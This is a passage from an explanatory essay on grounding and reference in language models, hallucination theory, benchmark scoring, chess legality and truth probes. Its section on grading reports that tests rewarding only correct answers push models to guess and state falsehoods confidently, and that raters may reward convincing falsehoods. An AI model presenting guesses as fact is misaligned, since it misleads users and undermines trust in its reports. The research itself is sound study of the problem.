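Piantadosi and Hill allow that reference matters for some concepts, but they treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. This is sensible, but it means their account has to be combined with another for words such as "water" and "Einstein", where reference matters.

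### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding". In the first four, a word is linked to sensory images, other words, a stored body of facts or the understanding that two speakers share. Each of these links connects one representation to another, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only the fifth, reference to things in the world, addresses the problem Harnad raised. In their view, a state refers to a thing only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so, as the frog's response to flies does.

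They argue that text indirectly meets the condition about information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others say or write, but their statements are still about uranium. A language model adds one more link to this chain of reports.

The condition about function is harder to meet, because next-token prediction compares a model's outputs only with other text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can enable a model to meet it. When people rank a model's responses partly by whether they are true, they judge them against the world. If the trained model then produces a false statement, it has failed at something its training selected it to do, so it has misrepresented the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that worked examples in a prompt, such as the colour codes, can temporarily give a model such a function. They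 also think Othello-GPT may have acquired the function of tracking legal moves from its training on game transcripts.

One weakness is that raters reward what they believe. A false statement that convinces every rater is rewarded as much as a true one, so training may have selected the model to produce statements that raters accept. The usual answer for the frog is that catching flies helped frogs to survive, whether or not anything approved of the catch. That answer does not help here, because a true statement helps the model in training only by winning approval. The developers' intention that the model be truthful could matter too, since Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may give some artificial systems their functions, but the meaning would then again depend on people outside the system, which Harnad wanted to avoid. Training that grades a program by running it is less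 open to the objection about raters, though it covers programming much better than biography.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding, in which case their success would not be evidence that they have it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters, but regards the problem as unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a grounded model understands or knows anything.

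### A wrong birth date and an invented citation

Suppose that an assistant gives the year of Albert Einstein's birth as 1889, when it was 1879. It also cites an article called "Tidal Memory in Mussels", by two real biologists in a real journal, although nobody ever wrote such an article. (Both errors are made up for illustration.)

| Account | Wrong birth date | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary and octopus arguments | No meaning of its own; readers interpret it as false | No meaning of its own; readers look for an article and find none |
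| Causal chains | False statement about Einstein | The title names nothing, but the authors' names refer |
| Conceptual role | A wrong link in a mostly correct web of concepts | Meaningful, though no article corresponds to it |
| Trained function | The assistant failed to state a fact | The assistant failed again, by presenting the article as real |

Suppose an assistant writes "Einstein was born in 1889." Einstein was born in 1879, but the assistant has made a false statement about him only if its word "Einstein" refers to him. If the name referred to nobody, the sentence would not give anyone's birth year, and if it referred to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was born in 1889, the sentence would be true. Sceptics who deny that the assistant's words refer to anything therefore can't say that the assistant itself made a false statement about Einstein, but they can say that the sentence is false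 as readers interpret it.

The causal and conceptual-role accounts can disagree about whom a name refers to when a model makes many mistakes about the same person. If a model attributed everything Gödel did to "Peano", a pure role account would take the name to refer to Gödel, because the model's concept would have Gödel's role. The model would then be mostly right about Gödel and only have his name wrong. On the causal account, the name would still refer to Peano, and the model would be mostly wrong about him. Counting a model's errors about a person therefore requires first deciding whom its words refer to.

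The functional account also depends on how the model was trained. A base model that writes 1889 while continuing a careless student's essay may be doing exactly what training selected it to do, but the same words would be a failure from an assistant trained to be truthful.

The title in the invented citation names no article, so the sentence "'Tidal Memory in Mussels' is thirty pages long" is about nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are false or neither true nor false. Anyone who cites the article also claims that two particular biologists published something with that title. That claim is false, because the names refer to real biologists who published no such article. The role account best explains why a reader can guess what the article would report before discovering that it does not exist.

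An empty name does not show that whoever introduced it had lost touch with the world. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. He later proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which became known as Vulcan, but no such planet exists. Only "Neptune" refers to something, because of what the solar system contains rather than how well Le Verrier understood it. He had evidence for Vulcan, whereas the assistant has none for its article, but evidence affects whether a claim is justified, not whether a name refers.

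None of these accounts, therefore, gives much support to the argument that errors prove a lack of grounding. For a sceptic who relies on the octopus, errors are irrelevant because the octopus's best replies are as meaningless as its mistakes. On the causal account, Luke's false message refers as well as a true one would. On the functional account, even frequent errors are compatible with representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a prey animal may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does it much less harm than a missed predator. Errors matter most on the role account, but only if they are so widespread that a word loses its place among related concepts. That would be true of a model that consistently treated Einstein as a vegetable, but not of one that got a single date wrong.

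Even if a language model's words refer to things, that does not show that it has a good model of the world. Luke's word refers to Peano, but Luke could not answer any questions about Peano's life.

### What images, tools and experiments change

Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that language models increasingly handle images or sound as well as text, and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools. On Harnad's account, images should help a great deal, because they supply the sensory connection that the dictionary lacked.

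Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking a word to an image leaves open what connects the image to the world, since an image is another representation. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings, as a language model learns to predict the next token. The recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, but the network would still have only recordings.

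They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. For example, they argue that CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, does not refer, because nothing in its training gives it the function of being accurate about the world. This is hard to accept, since a caption usually matches a photograph because of what was in front of the camera, and that match seems at least as closely tied to the facts as a rater's approval is.

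Their argument that a body isn't enough to make a language model's words refer is stronger. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body gives it no new function. They do accept that an agent in a virtual world can refer to objects there. That agent learned an unfamiliar object's name, such as "dax", and training rewarded it for picking up the right object when asked.

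On the causal account, a model does not need a camera to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to hold ordinary conversations, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. Images would matter more for introducing new names, since a model given a photograph of an unknown beetle would have something to name.

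Piantadosi and Hill think images and experiments would enrich concepts that already have some meaning. They compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which added to the concept behind a word that already had meaning. Millière and Buckner object that Ned Block's original theory of conceptual role included links to sensory inputs and behaviour. Access to perception and action would also help with this objection.

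On the functional account, it matters whether the results of tool use affect training. If developers reward an agent when its predictions about an experiment come true, they tie its function to the outcome rather than to a rater's opinion of the prediction. A search after training has a more limited effect. An assistant that searches a library catalogue for "Tidal Memory in Mussels" can find out that the article does not exist and withdraw the citation, but the search does not make the title refer to anything.

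## Why language models state plausible falsehoods

In November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of responding "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations for such errors. Learning to predict text makes some of them likely even if the text contains no mistakes, and the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

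### What counts as a hallucination

Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, defines a hallucination by three conditions:

1. The output misrepresents its target, according to the standard way of interpreting outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is unintended.
3. It comes from the model's own generation and not from an error in the training data or the prompt.

The first condition makes hallucination depend partly on how people read an output. Rathkopf's example is a website that generates realistic pictures of cats. People normally assume that a photograph shows a particular animal, so these pictures misrepresent something, although a visitor who knows they are generated can still learn what cats look like from them. Similarly, an invented biologist is a hallucination in an assistant's answer to a factual question, but not in a short story the user asked for.

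A lie does not meet the second condition because the liar means to mislead. An idealisation, such as a physics problem that ignores friction, does not meet it either, because scientists introduce the distortion deliberately and allow for it in their conclusions.

The third condition excludes copied errors. An assistant that gives Einstein's year of birth as 1889 has copied an error if it is repeating a web page in its training data, but has hallucinated if every page gives 1879. Training shapes both outputs, so the distinction depends on whether the falsehood was already in the data. Someone without access to the data may be unable to tell which occurred.

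A language model that answers without enough information is guessing, and the guess may be right. A wrong guess stated as fact is a kind of hallucination that researchers often call a confabulation. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), one sign of confabulation is that the model gives incompatible answers when asked the same question again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

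Some machine-learning researchers instead define a hallucination as an output too unlike the data. Rathkopf discusses a 2025 study by Aithal and colleagues, who count an output x as a hallucination if q(x) ≤ ε, where q is the probability density of real data and ε is a small threshold. They studied image generators, which tend to smooth over the gaps between distinct kinds of example, so they can produce an anatomically impossible hand. In their tests, their filter removed 95 per cent of the hallucinations and kept most of the other images.

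Rathkopf objects that scientists are looking for things the existing data do not show. Suppose a program trained on known proteins proposes an unfamiliar shape, and a laboratory then finds a protein with that shape. The density definition would still classify the proposal as a hallucination, and the filter might have thrown away a discovery. Rathkopf's definition avoids this problem because it compares the output with what the data are about.

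### Why error-free text still leads to errors

A network trained only on true text can still produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove this by relating producing valid statements to classifying statements as valid or invalid. They show that a well-calibrated network must produce errors if it would do badly at classification.

They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. The training text contains only members of V. The classification test takes half its statements from the same source as the training text and half at random from E. Nobody trains the network as a classifier, but its probabilities can serve as one. A statement counts as valid if the network gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

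err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the network is an error.
- err_class is the share of statements in the test that the network misclassifies.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the network gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

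Suppose that the only statements are birthdays, so that each person has one true statement and 364 false ones. Then |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the network misclassifies 10 per cent of the test and δ is 0.01, at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or 18.7 per cent, of the statements it generates are false. (The last two inputs are invented.)

The inequality follows from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. First, it may accept an error because the network gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the network generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. Second, the classifier may reject a valid statement because the network gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated network gives all such low-probability statements together about as much probability as they have in real text. At most |V| of them are valid, so the valid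 ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must go to errors.

Two simple programs never make errors. One always answers "I don't know", and the other repeats random passages from its error-free training data. Both have a large δ, because they put all their probability on statements that make up only part of real text. This makes them poor predictors of text, so next-token training pushes a network away from behaving like them. If a network gave the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling all those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so training tends to make δ small. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

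The inequality does not explain why a network would misclassify statements. One reason is that the network may be a poor model of the subject. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model must make the same prediction after "He lost it and was completely out of ..." and "She lost it and was completely out of ...", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common and the only possible endings are "his mind" and "her mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

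Recent models have subtler limits of this kind. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The network receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Birthdays that occur only once

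Misclassification also happens because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a network whose training data lacked the date has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for such facts. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that "I don't know" is also valid. The training data consist of N examples, each a question with a valid response. The singleton rate s is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

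err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 0.20 and the network is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed error rate depends on the amount of data as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This is an approximation for very large data sets. The percentage refers to mentions, not people. If the data mention Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once. The error rate likewise applies when each person is asked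 about as often as their birthday appears in the training data. Someone who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors, while questions about Einstein should produce hardly any.

Facts that occur only once in the data matter because they can be used to estimate how often new facts will appear, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the data appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday statements will concern people the network has never read about. Real texts give dates for these people, so a good predictor of text has to produce dates too, and nearly all of its dates for them will be wrong.

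Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible, by describing a perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate, given enough data, is barely above s. The bound assumes error-free data and a single way of writing each fact, and they expect more errors where these assumptions fail. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

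The theorem is less helpful with invented citations such as "Tidal Memory in Mussels". Researchers publicise their work, so a real article usually appears on several web pages, and the singleton rate for articles should be low. Yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network is a poor model in this case because it stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, but it means the numerical bound does not account for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

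### How grading rewards a guess

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucinations, but finished assistants still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues attribute this persistence to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose that a model's best answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. On such a test, giving that answer earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, and abstaining is better. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns

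p − L(1 − p),

where L is the penalty for an error. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Confidence above which answering pays | Average score of a 30%-confident answer | Average score of an 80%-confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which that answer might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

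They then compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the set once with no mention of the scoring, and once with an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers would receive credit. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
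| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini ranked higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors. The instruction reversed the ranking and more than tripled GPT-5-mini's errors. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 per cent more of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points, so most of its earlier abstentions had been justified. Its weights were the same in both runs, so a model's hallucination rate depends heavily on when it answers as well as on what it has learned.

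In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy on four more capable models. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The percentages below are for SimpleQA when the models weren't told how they would be scored. The error rates are calculated from the reported scores with and without a penalty for errors.

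| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered accuracy in all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a test's penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. When the prompt included the penalty, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the models used it to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

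But stating the penalty did not eliminate the models' overconfidence. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. Users also rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be, so a model that abstains well when instructed to may still guess in ordinary use.

Simple arithmetic shows that this kind of grading favours guessing, but it is harder to establish that such grading is the main reason hallucinations persist. The experiment shows that a developer who wanted a higher accuracy score would have a reason to reject the check, but not that developers have rejected such methods for this reason. Human raters who prefer a convincing falsehood to an honest "I don't know" could produce the same behaviour without any leaderboard.

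### What "inevitable" means

Rathkopf argues that any model that generates complex outputs will sometimes hallucinate. A protein chain of 100 amino acids, for example, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. No realistic training set contains enough information to determine which outputs are genuine possibilities in a space that large, so a model that has to go beyond its examples will get some things wrong. Real examples also tend to lie in separate regions of the space of possible outputs, and a model that interpolates between two regions may produce something that belongs in neither.

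Kalai and colleagues respond to such claims by arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample, they describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise explains for a general audience that no model can reach 100 per cent accuracy, because some real questions are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

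The two positions are compatible because they concern different systems. The imagined program never hallucinates, but it also can't write a biography or propose a protein structure. Abstaining is easy when the question asks for a single date, but a biography contains dozens of details, and leaving out every doubtful one may leave little to read. The 2025 paper cites other theoretical work with a similar result. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid outputs or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. So a developer can avoid hallucinations, but only by making the model less useful. Rathkopf accepts that some individual outputs will be wrong and relies on checks outside the generator to deal with them.

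Errors can be inevitable without being frequent. Rathkopf's arguments do not establish an error rate, and the 20 per cent in the birthday example does not apply to an assistant that can search the web. The theorem assumes that the system learns about birthdays only from its training examples, whereas such an assistant may find the obituary. The more general inequality still holds for an assistant, but further training can make δ so large that the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to zero.

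Search does not remove the incentive to make up an answer, because a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Search also does little for errors such as miscounted letters, where the model already has all the information it needs.

### Rates measured in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test released in October 2026, covers factual questions in business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model can therefore have a high rate while getting most questions right.

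Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. The test also gives a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

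If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, these figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions and gave a partial answer or none on about 10 per cent. Its hallucination rate would be roughly 70 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon was correct on only about 59 per cent of questions, but it was wrong on about 5 per cent and gave a partial answer or none on more than a third. A test that counted only correct answers would rank Claude Fable 5.1 first, although it made more than four times as many errors.

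Only four of the first 40 models tested scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score has since risen to 54. Easier questions cannot explain the rise, because the October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

But a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis found in September 2026 that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1 per cent.

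## What false statements show about a model of the world

The argument that language models have no model of the world because they make things up has three premises:

1. A system with a model of the world would check its statements against that model before making them.
2. A system that did so would not state falsehoods as fluently as truths.
3. Language models state falsehoods as fluently as truths.
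4. Therefore, language models have no model of the world.

Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* attributes to Gary Marcus roughly the argument that a system that could model the world would never make the ridiculous mistakes language models make. Marcus states the argument more carefully in his June 2025 essay.

### Marcus's case from chess

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. He accepts that they can be incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a single false statement would not show that a system lacks a world model. His evidence that large language models lack them is a pattern of errors, and chess is his main example.

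A program can continue the first few moves of a chess game from statistics alone, without any record of the board, because those moves are so standardised. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, but by the middle of the game there are billions, and few of them occur in any database. Marcus says that language models get lost at that stage and begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight and correctly explained why, but it made that move in a game that a reader sent him. OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pawn, which was illegal because it would have exposed its own king to the enemy queen.

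The programmer yosefk reports a similar result in *LLMs aren't world models*. He deliberately played weak chess moves, which would have been rare in the model's training data, and around the tenth move the model tried to move a knight that was not there. As with the forced detours in Manhattan, the failure came in an unfamiliar situation.

Marcus's argument is best read as an inference to the best explanation. The rules of chess are few and fixed, and the models' training data repeats them many times and includes huge numbers of games. If a model can state a rule and then break it, its explanations and its moves apparently do not come from a single record of the game. It would be surprising if the same model kept better track of people's lives, which are far messier. In one of Marcus's examples, ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although thousands of web pages give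 his birthplace. Marcus also mentions a newspaper's summer reading list that attributed made-up books to real authors.

His conclusion goes further than this evidence. He wants something like the data structures of a physics engine, where a programmer can point to the entry for each object, but a network could have a world model in the minimal sense without that. He also wrote that Othello was the only solid case of a world model he knew of, and that nobody had found one in a more complicated game. Karvonen had already decoded and edited a chess board inside a network in 2024, though that network was trained only on chess.

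### How models of 2026 play

An independent leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, records how often a language model's first attempt at a move is legal. On each turn the model receives the current position, a diagram of the board and the moves so far. The table uses the leaderboard's figures from November 2026. The last column shows the calculated chance of at least one illegal first attempt in a 40-move game, assuming every move carries the same independent risk.

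| Model | Games | Legal at first attempt | Chance of an illegal attempt in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 299 | 47.8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 204 | 86.9% | 99.6% |
| o3 (2025) | 27 | 99.2% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort (2026) | 11 | 98.2% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort (2026) | 61 | 99.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort (2026) | 13 | 99.8% | 8% |

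Illegal moves used to be normal and are now rare, but an experienced human player makes hardly any, so Marcus's observation still has some force. Most of the recent models played few games. An older result complicates any claim about language models in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does not write out intermediate steps, chose a legal move on its first attempt 99.6 per cent of the time over 118 games, about twice the rate of the similarly named GPT-3.5 Turbo.

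These models could see the board, however. Marcus's complaint is partly that models cannot keep track of it, which blindfold play tests better. In *ChessArena* (2025), o3 played blindfold without a list of legal moves, and 2.1 per cent of its answers were illegal moves. Another 7.4 per cent were in a form that the program could not read. In *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), Tang, Cetin and colleagues gave models an opening as a list of moves and then told them only the opponent's latest move. Sakana's own system played one game against each of three unnamed frontier models, and the games ended in checkmate after 25 to 33 legal moves. One of the losing models lost its queen and then a rook through bad but legal moves. These games show that the models can keep track of a whole game, but Sakana chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how often the models fail to.

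GPT-5 at medium effort made no illegal first attempts in 22 games on the leaderboard, but Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist who has tested many language models at chess, reports in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a simple four-move sequence forced GPT-5 into an illegal move. A system can be reliable in ordinary games and still have gaps that a determined opponent can find.

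### Errors by people who know better

People have a model of the world but do not always check their statements against it, so a system with such a model would not necessarily do so either. In 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, testified in great detail about conversations in the White House. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared his testimony with Nixon's secret tapes. Dean had confidently reported remarks that nobody made at the meeting in question, yet he was right that the president knew about the cover-up. He had a good model of the situation even though many of his statements about it were false.

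Smaller slips are common. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus criticises systems that cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. He writes of "a tower of 8 pegs", but evidently means eight discs. A reader would not conclude from this slip that he cannot picture the puzzle.

Astral Codex Ten concludes more broadly that people have world models only in the sense that their messy thinking, when it works well, approximates a formal ideal. This may be hasty, since Marcus could reply that a person who says "pegs" for "discs" will correct the mistake as soon as someone asks, and will not then try to solve the puzzle with eight pegs. A more defensible premise is that a system with a world model can usually use it to catch errors that matter. On that premise, the lack of a model is only one of several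 possible explanations for a false statement.

A language model's false statements don't prove that it represents the world, because a sentence can be false as readers interpret it without the system misrepresenting anything, as with the wrong birth date for Einstein. Some defenders of language models disagree, arguing that only something that represents the world can misrepresent it.

### Faults in the model, in access and in the decision to speak

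Suppose an assistant says Harry Shearer is British. It may represent him as British, in which case its model of the world is wrong. It may have the right information but fail to retrieve it. Or it may have no definite information, and answer when it should have said it did not know.

Marcus reports that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American the next, depending on small details of the conversation. This looks more like unreliable access to a fact than a missing fact, since a system without the information would have no particular reason to name the right country. He also mentions a study by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode simple propositions faithfully but still fail to decode them that way. He suspects that the encoding will also fail for more complex propositions. The experiments with fruit grids similarly found that a model can have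 a map and still fail to use it.

Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to separate a stable answer from an arbitrary one. They ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the spread is

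H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the groups. Ten different birthdays in ten attempts give H = ln 10, or 2.30. Nine identical birthdays and one different one give about 0.33. A high value suggests that the model is making up the answer each time. A model that gives the same false answer every time scores zero, so the method cannot detect a settled misconception. The combination is informative, though. A wrong answer with a low spread points to a false representation, or to a falsehood the model has learned to repeat, while a wrong answer with a high spread points to missing information or unreliable access.

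Models can also estimate whether they know something. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly. The predictions were informative, and they rose when the researchers added a document containing the answer to the prompt. They were less well calibrated on kinds of questions not included in this training. Those models are now obsolete, but the study showed that a network can hold information about what it doesn't know that doesn't show in its ordinary answers.

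Ferrando and colleagues later looked for this information in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. They found some features that respond to names the model can state facts about and others that respond to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the assistant decline questions about people it could otherwise describe, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent details about people who did not exist.

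Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it does not know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

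The same mechanism may explain some errors that occur without intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. This would also explain the summer reading list. The writers on the list were well known, and a familiar name could prompt a title even if the model did not remember one.

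These interventions are good evidence that a language model can produce a false statement because it answers when it should have declined. The researchers caused the false statement about Batkin by changing features that control whether the model answers, without giving it any false information about him. But these features track whether a name is familiar, not whether the answer is true. They show that a network has a rough record of which subjects it has information about, which is much less than a model of the world that it could use to check each sentence.

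### Probes for truth

A probe that could read whether a network represents a sentence as true would more directly separate faults in what an assistant says from faults in what the network represents. If an assistant said that Shearer was British while the probe showed that the network represented this as false, the fault would lie in what the assistant said.

Several groups reported such probes in 2022 and 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested two of the methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they did not generalise properly. A probe that did well on sentences such as "Paris is in France" could fail on negated ones such as "Paris is not in France", so it was not detecting truth.

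A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product t × n is then 1 if the two things in the sentence belong together and −1 if they don't, whether or not the sentence is negated.

| Sentence | t | n | t × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 |
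| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. For plain sentences, t and t × n are identical, so a probe trained only on those may learn either. If it learns t × n, it will get every negated sentence wrong, labelling the true ones false and the false ones true.

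Later studies suggest that the earlier failure was largely due to the training sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites, and these probes worked better on new subjects. When they moved the model's activations along the direction they had found, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues found one direction that tracks truth for both plain and negated sentences, and another whose meaning reverses with negation. One would expect this from the algebra, and it explains the earlier failure without assuming that the networks have no representation of truth.

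Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection still applies. True sentences about simple geography are also widely believed and likely to appear in a reference work, so a probe may track either of those properties instead of truth. The studies mostly used short sentences about uncontroversial facts. To tell truth from popular belief, researchers would need sentences on which the two differ and for which the network has enough evidence to identify the truth. Until a probe passes such tests, its reading on a disputed statement is weak evidence about what the network represents as true.

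### Which errors count as evidence

An error is evidence against a model of the world only to the extent that it is more likely without one than with one. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(error | no model) / P(error | model).

Suppose that someone starts with even odds on whether a system has a model of the relevant subject. It gives a stranger's birthday wrongly. A system without a model would do this 99 per cent of the time, say, and a system that models people well but has never met this date would do it almost as often if it had to answer. The odds barely move. Now suppose that the system puts two white kings on a chess board. If the chance of this is 50 per cent without a model of the game and 2 per cent with one, the ratio is 25, and the probability that it has no such model rises from 50 to 96 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

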